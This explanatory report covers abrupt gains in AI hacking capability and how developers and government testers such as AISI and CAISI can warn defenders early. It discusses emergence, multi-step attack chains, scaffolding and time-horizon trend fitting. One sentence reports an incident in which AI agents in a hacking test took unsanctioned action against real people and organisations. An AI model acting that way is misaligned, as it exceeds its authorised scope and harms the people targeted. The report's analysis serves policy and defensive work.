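# Abrupt gains in AI hacking capability and early warning between AI developers and governments

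## What early warning of AI hacking capability involves

Early warning of AI hacking capability means finding out that a new AI model can break into computer systems, and telling governments and defenders before attackers have a model that can do the same. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer can train a model for software work and find afterwards that it is also good at hacking, because hacking skill can grow out of more ordinary skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article about the Anthropic model that brought the subject to wide notice in April 2026, traces that model's abilities to its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

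A warning is more useful the longer its lead time, the interval between the warning and the moment attackers can use the capability. The maximum lead time depends on how developers make and release a model.

### From training run to public release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and code, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that engineers can run and test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, also mentions a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Testers want such a version because when a model refuses to attack a practice server, they can't tell whether it could have done so.

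| Stage | What exists | Who can find out what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints of an unfinished model | The developer, if it tests them |
| Internal use | A version that staff use in their own work | Staff, and any outside testers the developer lets in |
| Limited access | A finished model for chosen organisations | Those organisations as well |
| General release | A public service, usually with safeguards | Anyone, including independent researchers and attackers |
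| Open weights | Parameters that anyone can download and run | Anyone, and no developer can take the model back |

Mythos Preview went through the first three stages in early 2026. Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would have very strong general abilities, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and on 7 April Anthropic announced it for selected partners only, under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. In the six weeks between those dates, only Anthropic and those it gave access could test the model. General release came in June with a later model, which Anthropic offered to everyone as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in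 cybersecurity and biology, and to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

The last row of the table usually involves a different developer, whose open-weight model catches up with another developer's closed one. AISI, the UK government's model tester, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model on hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is four months, a warning at first internal use, six weeks before the announcement, would give defenders about a third more time. Theft of the model or misuse by an insider could shorten that time.

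A model's full capability can remain unclear even after its release. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview after its first tests, and it performed better than the earlier one. A good result is evidence that a checkpoint has at least that much ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers had an early version or gave it too few resources.

### The two government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since then. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of 1 to 2 November 2023. Companies at the summit committed to working with the institute to test frontier models before deployment. The institute now shares its findings with AI companies,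 national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A separate body, the National Cyber Security Centre, advises businesses.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which adds that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.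 NIST says companies take part voluntarily, so CAISI can examine an unreleased model only once its developer offers it.

CAISI has since been renamed again and now appears on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported the September order behind the change. Most of the center's published evaluations carry the older name.

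### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and getting through a network

Offensive cyber capability covers three kinds of work, and a model can be good at one and poor at the next.

**Finding a vulnerability** means spotting a mistake in software that someone could abuse. Attackers most want zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

**Building a working exploit** means turning the flaw into something that gives an attacker control. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a proof of concept, which shows only that a bug is real and reachable. The paper describes a benchmark that gives models 41 known and already repaired flaws in the engine that runs web code inside Chrome. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could regularly use them to take control of the program. A test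 that stopped at the proof of concept would have missed most of the difference between the models.

Completing an intrusion requires chaining many steps across several machines, from first reconnaissance to control of a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even AISI's hardest capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a self-contained target to retrieve a hidden string, test skills in isolation. AISI therefore also uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that the model could break into a well-defended company.

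Defenders need the same skills as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that finding a vulnerability allows an attacker to exploit it or a defender to patch it first. An exploit can show a maintainer which of a hundred reported bugs is urgent, and companies pay testers to try to break into their networks. Some of these skills have more benign uses than others. In its monitoring of Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats vulnerability detection as having frequent benign uses, exploit development as high-risk with some benign uses, and making computer worms as prohibited.

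It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, considered how AI might change each, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. The case for early warning does not require one, because if the same model can find vulnerabilities and help fix them, much depends on who gets to use it first.

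### What makes a gain abrupt

AI models have been getting better at hacking quickly for years. AISI notes that in early 2024 the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks. A new model should therefore be expected to outperform all earlier ones, but a gain is abrupt only if measured capability rises well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date.

That definition needs a measure and a trend. For the measure, AISI uses the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In its testing setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes: it would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert that long. For the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period. If *H*₀ is the time horizon at a starting date *t*₀, and *D* is the doubling time in months, the curve predicts

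$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{(t-t_0)/D}$$

The horizon grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Both rates are steady, so someone who knows the curve can plan for the next point on it. But if the curve predicts one hour for a given month and a new model reaches four hours, the model is two doublings ahead. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it has arrived more than nine months early, and anyone planning by the curve has that much less time to prepare.

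AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months, estimated in November 2025, and a revised estimate of 4.7 months from February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed substantially above both trends. AISI did not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and the two call for different responses. After an isolated break, growth returns to its old pace from a higher level. If the trend has steepened, later models will also reach a given capability sooner than the earlier trends predict.

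An abrupt gain is also different from crossing a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers a warning or a safeguard. Steady growth will eventually take a model past any fixed threshold, and a large jump can still leave it below one. The distinction matters legally in the United States because Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold to determine which models it covers, regardless of how surprising they are.

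Public attention can rise suddenly even when capability has been growing for some time. After Anthropic's announcement, Goldstein wrote in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the world appeared to have crossed a threshold. Many readers were hearing about the matter for the first time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis by the think tank IAPS, points out that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump in February 2026. AISI's measurements show a real step up in April, but the headlines made it look as if models had no such skills before.

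Publicity about a new hacking capability can reduce the time defenders have to act. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system in the United States, holds that defenders have time only while hostile actors either do not know that a capability exists or cannot get hold of it. Once hostile actors learn of the capability through publicity, defenders have time only while those actors cannot obtain it.

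### Capability, vulnerability and incident reports

Three kinds of report circulate in this field, and people readily assume that a channel built for one kind handles all three.

A **capability report** is a notice that a model can do something dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a fictional case in which a company's tests, partway through a training run, show that its model has suddenly become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells a government coordinator, who informs the agency responsible for defending that infrastructure.

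A **vulnerability report** describes a flaw in a particular piece of software. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could have let an attacker crash machines running it. The flaw now has a patch.

An **incident report** describes something that has already happened. AISI published one in 2026, after AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

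The OpenBSD case shows why the difference matters. A maintainer who receives that report learns that one old bug needs fixing. The report need not mention that a model found the bug, let alone that the same model can find thousands more in other software. A channel for vulnerability reports could lead to a patch in every case and still leave a government unaware of the new capability. An incident report may reveal the capability, but only after someone has used it.

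Of the three, capability reports have had the least settled place in government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to give the government certain test results. The main recipient was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. As of mid-2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found no US government body whose main task was to collect such reports and pass them on. CAISI runs capability evaluations and, under its new name, has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST's news pages, but this guidance does not itself create an office to receive incident reports.

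### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a duty to report some test results.
- **November 2023:** Companies at the UK's AI Safety Summit commit to tests before deployment.
- **August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic opens an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff.
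- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only.
- **May 2026:** AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed its earlier trends.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners.
- **September 2026:** A presidential order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

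## Why hacking capability might or might not rise abruptly

AISI's measurements put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above the trend of earlier models, but they don't explain why. People who expect more jumps point to how attacks work, since one failed step can ruin the whole attack, and to how companies train, test and release models. People who doubt it point out that language models have mostly improved smoothly as they grew, and that large jumps are uncommon in the history of other technologies. The disagreement matters in practice because only some causes of a jump show up in measurements beforehand.

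### An attack is a chain of steps

An intrusion succeeds only if every step it depends on succeeds, so a small gain in reliability at each step can make a large difference to the whole. AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another, it completes all of them with probability

$$P = p^{32}$$

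The middle column below gives the result for four values of *p*. The last column gives the result when the model can retry each failed step once.

| Success rate per attempt | Whole attack, one attempt per step | Whole attack, up to two attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72.5% |
| 97% | 37.7% | 97.2% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 99.7% |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 97%, its success rate for the whole attack rises elevenfold. Tests of single steps would show a slight improvement, while tests of whole attacks would show the model going from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than a third of the time. AISI found roughly this pattern in Mythos Preview, with continued improvement on self-contained puzzles and significant improvement on attacks of many steps. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing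 was the model's ability to both make the pieces of an exploit and join them into complete attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a chain of only two steps, finding a weakness and exploiting it, and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in the second. If earlier models could already find weaknesses, an advance in exploiting them was enough to complete the chain.

But going from 90% to 97% is already a big improvement, because the model fails less than a third as often. Suppose instead that each new model fails half as often per step as the one before, starting from 10%. Successive models would then complete the whole attack about 3%, 19%, 44%, 67% and 82% of the time. That rise is fast, but anyone who knew the failure rate per step could have calculated it in advance. Multiplication makes steady progress look steep to people who track only complete attacks,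 but it doesn't put a model ahead of the trend in per-step reliability.

This affects how to read AISI's results, because a time horizon already accounts for task length. In the same simple model, the number of steps an AI can complete with 80% reliability is about 2 if it fails at 10% of steps, 7 if it fails at 3% and 22 if it fails at 1%. The horizon roughly doubles each time the failure rate halves, so if the failure rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. If an AI lands well above a time-horizon trend, the number of steps in the tasks can't fully explain it.

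### When the steps are not independent

Steps in a real attack do affect one another, and this can make the rise either sharper or gentler.

The rise is sharper when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 31 steps in a 32-step attack, but only 10% of the time at the other. It completes about 7% of attacks. A tester who knew only its average success rate per step, 96%, would have expected 29%. If the next model succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time and is otherwise the same, it completes 66%.

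The rise in capability is more gradual when a model's success rate per step varies between runs. Suppose a model settles on a sound plan in half its runs and succeeds at 99.9% of steps, but goes wrong early in the other half and succeeds at 80%. Its average success rate per step is about 90%, for which the formula predicts that it will complete 3% of attacks, but it completes about 48%. A model like this would begin to finish whole attacks well before the formula predicts, so the jump in later models would be smaller.

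Retries can matter more than either. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, allowing one retry per step raises its chance of completing the attack from 3.4% to 72.5%, the same as if its success rate per step had risen to 99%. This assumes that the model detects the failure, that it can go back, and that the second attempt has a fresh chance of working. If the model failed because it lacked some knowledge, repetition won't help, but targeting another machine or flaw might, because that requires different knowledge. In the calculation, an alternative route counts the same as a retry. Retries and alternative routes both make the rise come earlier, so moderately reliable models already complete some attacks.

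An attacker can also repeat the entire attack. If each attack has a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 independent targets has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Lohn lists the need to penetrate all defences as an advantage for defenders, and the need for only one success as an advantage for attackers. The first is true within a single attack, and the second is true across many.

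If somebody is watching the network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm and end the attack, leaving the attacker no retry. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but alarms carry no penalty there.

### Sudden abilities in language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered published results for several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and plotted their scores against the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² training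 operations, or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). LaMDA models stayed close to zero until about 10²³ operations, or 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models trained with thirty to fifty times as many did substantially better.

When performance stays flat as models grow, experts can misjudge the cause. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. More scale turned out to be enough, as Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had proposed.

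In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words or numbers. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters gets a single token right with a probability that rises smoothly as the model grows:

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \quad \alpha < 0$$

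Here *c* and *α* are constants. If an answer is *L* tokens long and scores a point only when every token is correct, then

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p(N)^{L}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L\,(1-p(N))$$

The first expression repeats the 32-step calculation with tokens in place of steps. As models get larger, it stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the second falls gradually, even though both describe the same answers from the same models. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but say the approximation still matches the shape of the published curves.

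"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability appeared suddenly when answers of four or five digits were scored as right or wrong, but the same answers showed smooth improvement when scored by how many tokens needed correcting. On a much larger set of problems, even the small models did better than chance. The usual tests had been too short to tell a very low success rate from zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

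The point about short tests also applies to hacking. A model that completes a 32-step attack 3.4% of the time has about a 70% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Its testers might report that it can't do the task, and then be surprised by its successor.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual gains, and found that on six of their tasks the models' predictions were improving while their scores stayed flat. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't build up over a long answer, and the smoother measurements didn't predict the model size at which a jump would come. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the 2023 paper fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

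Later work has left the question open. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also think Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for a jump too high. On the measure used for BIG-Bench, four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off of 100.

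Some experimental evidence also supports real jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that jumps on two multi-subject exams remained when unfinished checkpoints were tested with scores that give credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that harsh scoring can create false jumps but still reports discontinuous behaviour in small models. In contrast, Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang, who found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models. That is good evidence about models in general, but weaker evidence about a single leading model, whose jump would hardly move a curve fitted to thousands. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these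 abilities as contested.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Berti and colleagues also review, trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, identical except for their random starting values. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. This finding bears most on early warning because a developer can't afford the hundreds of full-size training runs needed to estimate the odds. It trains one model, which may gain the ability a generation earlier or later than the odds would suggest. The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, with a partial check on somewhat larger ones, so nobody knows how far the finding holds for frontier models.

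### When all-or-nothing scoring is the right scoring

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that nothing sudden happens inside the models, that would be less reassuring for hacking than for arithmetic. A nearly correct sum can earn partial credit, but an attacker who needs control of a network and completes only 31 of the 32 steps doesn't have it. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore a fair measure of what the attacker gets, even though it misleads researchers about how a model learns.

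So a jump in completed attacks can result from the scoring method and still be a real change in the danger. The smooth score lets testers see that change coming if they record how far each attempt got, not just whether it reached the end.

Many attacks benefit the attacker before they are complete. A thief who reaches a file server can copy its files without controlling the rest of the network. This kind of damage should rise more gradually than the rate of complete takeovers, which is one reason to doubt that an abrupt gain on a test like AISI's would bring an equally abrupt rise in harm.

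### New methods and much larger training runs

A new training method can change the trend in how reliably models complete each step, which a longer chain of steps cannot do. AISI's own data probably include an example. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute as dating its faster trend from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, which helps in tasks where one mistake spoils the rest. The timing is consistent with the training method having caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

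A new method has a larger immediate effect if developers already own more computing power than it needs. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a forum discussion, attributes this argument to Shulman and Sandberg, who call this a hardware overhang. With an overhang, developers can use the method at full scale from the start, whereas ordinarily they would start small and expand as they bought more machines.

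A much larger training run can also cause an abrupt gain, without any new idea. Suppose developers usually multiply the computation in their largest training run by four each year, and one of them multiplies it by sixteen. Even if the resulting model is only as capable as its size predicts, it arrives a year early. This is a jump when capability is plotted against time, though not when it is plotted against computation. The timing matters to defenders because it determines how long they have to prepare.

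The usual reply is that large training runs are expensive, so developers try a new method on small models first, which should produce a weaker version before the strong one. But the weaker version may exist only inside the company, and outsiders can be slow to recognise a change even after release. In November 2025, AISI's estimate still matched the slower trend, about a year after the faster one began.

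### Ability that better testing draws out

A model may have abilities that nobody has yet got it to show. Elicitation means drawing these out through better instructions, more attempts, or a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and memory). The retry column in the table above is a simple example. In the 90% row, a scaffold that checks each step and tries again raises the same model's success rate from 3.4% to 72.5%.

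In a well-documented example from general reasoning, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, did better than ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. Someone who tried it only on a small model would have concluded that it didn't work. Scaffolds can make a comparable difference. Riegler and colleagues cite a test in which one model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

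Critics can fairly say that a higher score from a new scaffold is not a jump in the model itself. Testers can check whether the scaffold explains the score by running the old model in it and seeing whether the gap between the two models closes. Sometimes most of the skill comes from the scaffold. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small model, and it found all nine planted flaws in a test program. When they removed the hand-made parts of the pipeline, it confirmed none.

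The distinction matters less to defenders than to scientists, because defenders face the whole system, whichever part of it improved. Elicitation is awkward because a better scaffold can appear months after a model's release, when the developer has finished its tests and the government has read the results.

### Progress that outsiders do not see

Suppose a company improves its models steadily and releases one a year. If the models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, each release will have nearly six times the time horizon of the last. The company will see many small gains, but outsiders will see a large jump with each release. If the company instead releases a model every two months, each will have a time horizon about a third longer than the last, and no single release will stand out.

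Neither case is an abrupt gain by the definition used here, since every model performs as the trend predicted. The apparent jump still puts defenders at a disadvantage, because they plan around the models they know about.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic described a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. At the earlier rate of progress, two months should have brought a modest gain, so a long gap between releases doesn't explain the leap. Release dates are an imperfect guide, though, because a company can work on two models at once and finish them close together.

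### Hacking skill as a by-product

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that every other lab is pursuing the kind of general improvements that gave Mythos Preview its hacking skill. Much of hacking is reading code closely, reasoning about what it will do in odd circumstances, and keeping at a task for hours. A company that wants its model to program better trains it to do all of these things. If the company tests only programming, the first evidence of a new hacking skill may come from whoever happens to try hacking with the model.

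A skill that develops as a by-product of general progress need not appear suddenly. If hacking improves along with coding and reasoning, ordinary coding benchmarks, which are among the most closely watched in the industry, give some indication of its progress. AISI has also tracked hacking directly since 2023. The argument for abrupt gains is stronger for narrower skills that broader tests can miss, such as turning a known flaw into control of a program. Mythos Preview was far better at this than the other models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

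### The case for steady progress

The best-established regularity in the field is that language models get better at predicting text along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add computation, data and parameters. This supports those who doubt that hacking capability will rise abruptly. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. But a smooth average can hide jumps in particular skills. Berti and colleagues recount an example from Ganguli and colleagues, in which accuracy on three-digit addition went from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. This is less sudden than it sounds, because the last model was thirteen times the size of the one before it, and there were no results in between to show how accuracy rose.

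Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the best-known general argument against sudden leaps. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. Christiano was writing about AI's effect on the whole economy, and predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in any single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

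Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in that debate, agreed that a precursor nearly always exists but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. For example, a nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining reaction has almost everything a finished reactor has but produces hardly any power.

Hacking falls somewhere between these two pictures. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps is only slightly worse at each step than one that succeeds at 97%, but it completes a tenth as many attacks. That makes it far less useful, though not useless, because an attacker with enough targets would still succeed now and then, and defenders would have real break-ins to learn from. Christiano's argument therefore gives some reason to expect early cases, but less reason to expect them years ahead, since a claim about the world economy over four years is compatible with a very fast change in one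 skill over four months.

Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever people are working to improve, but thinks features that nobody is optimising can change quickly. He uses this to explain why humans so far outstripped chimpanzees, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. By the same reasoning, hacking skill could also rise abruptly if it is a by-product of training for other things.

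Past technological trends provide a rough check on how often abrupt jumps occur. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in fields such as ships, bridges, explosives and computer chess. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology stood at 600 units and was gaining two a year, and a new device reached 800 five years later, that was 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. In 12 of the 38 (32%), a jump of at least a hundred years also stood clearly apart from the earlier trend.

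Those shares are high partly because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they regard the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Only 1.4% of new data points in a trend made a large, clear jump. Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate investigation, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

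The AI Impacts survey measures leaps in years of progress, which limits what it can show about hacking. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by almost 50 million. A model that arrived nine months early would be a serious problem for defenders but too small a leap to register on the survey's scale. The survey is therefore good evidence against enormous leaps but provides little evidence about leaps of a few months.

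Gradual improvement can produce an abrupt jump when it crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but until 1919 none could fly the distance, so ships held the speed record for the crossing. When an aeroplane finally had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. In the same way, an attack with one step that no model can manage stays out of reach while models improve at the other steps, then becomes possible once a model can do that step. Grace also points out that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

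Two of Grace's other observations support those who expect jumps. Trends in features of a product that were not its main purpose, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the rest. This fits Christiano's exception. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in hacking capability is a reason to expect faster growth afterwards, and it would be unwise to assume that Mythos Preview was a one-off.

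### Which mechanisms leave advance signs

Testers get the most warning when an attack requires a long chain of steps. Before a model can complete the attack reliably, it gets further than its predecessors, fails less often at each step, and succeeds once in thirty or a hundred attempts. Testers will see this if they record partial progress and run enough attempts. When a single step blocks the attack, they can see where models get stuck and work out what would follow if a model got past that step, but they can't tell when one will.

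When hacking skill grows as a by-product of better coding and reasoning, rising scores in those areas are a sign of it. But those scores indicate only a general rise, so separate tests are still needed for finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network.

New training methods, larger runs and long gaps between releases all leave evidence inside the company. The developer has results from small-scale trials, knows how much computation it has committed, and can test checkpoints during training. Outsiders don't have this information unless the developer shares it. If Zhao and colleagues' results hold for large models, even the developer may be surprised by what a particular run has learned, and would have to test that run to find out.

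Gains from better elicitation come with the least warning. If a model's results vary widely between scaffolds, it may have more ability to draw out, but the variation doesn't show when someone will do so. The improvement may come from someone the developer doesn't know, working on a model that has been public for months, in which case there is no training run to inspect or release to delay.

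## Measuring the trend and testing for a break

The usual method for measuring the trend against which new models are compared comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that published it for software work in March 2025. AISI and several independent researchers have since applied it to hacking. The method works best when a model passes some of a test's tasks and fails others. Mythos Preview passed all of AISI's longest tasks, so the method could show that it was well ahead of the trend but not by how much.

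### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

The tester first collects tasks that a computer can mark and that take people very different amounts of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute's own suite has 96 self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours.

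Researchers then time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

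Next, the models attempt the same tasks under fixed conditions. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, so that old and new models have the same resources.

Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

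Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The tester picks the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. AISI prefers the stricter 80% horizon, which comes from setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t*:

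$$h_{80} = h \, e^{-(\ln 4)/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap is more than two doublings, so comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon can suggest a large jump that did not happen.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. It also averages over tasks that suit models and tasks that don't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

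### From time horizons to a doubling time

With a horizon for each model, the tester plots them against release dates. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_2 h_i = a + \frac{d_i}{D} + e_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the release date of model *i*, in months, and *D* is the doubling time. The last term, *e*ᵢ, is the model's distance from the line, in doublings. The earlier steps don't use the release date, so if the points fall on a line, that isn't an artifact of the method.

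Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, and found a doubling time of 207 days. They then randomly resampled the tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculated the doubling time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope of the line more than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together.

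A recent reanalysis supports them on this. Kwa and colleagues treated each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. If the human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

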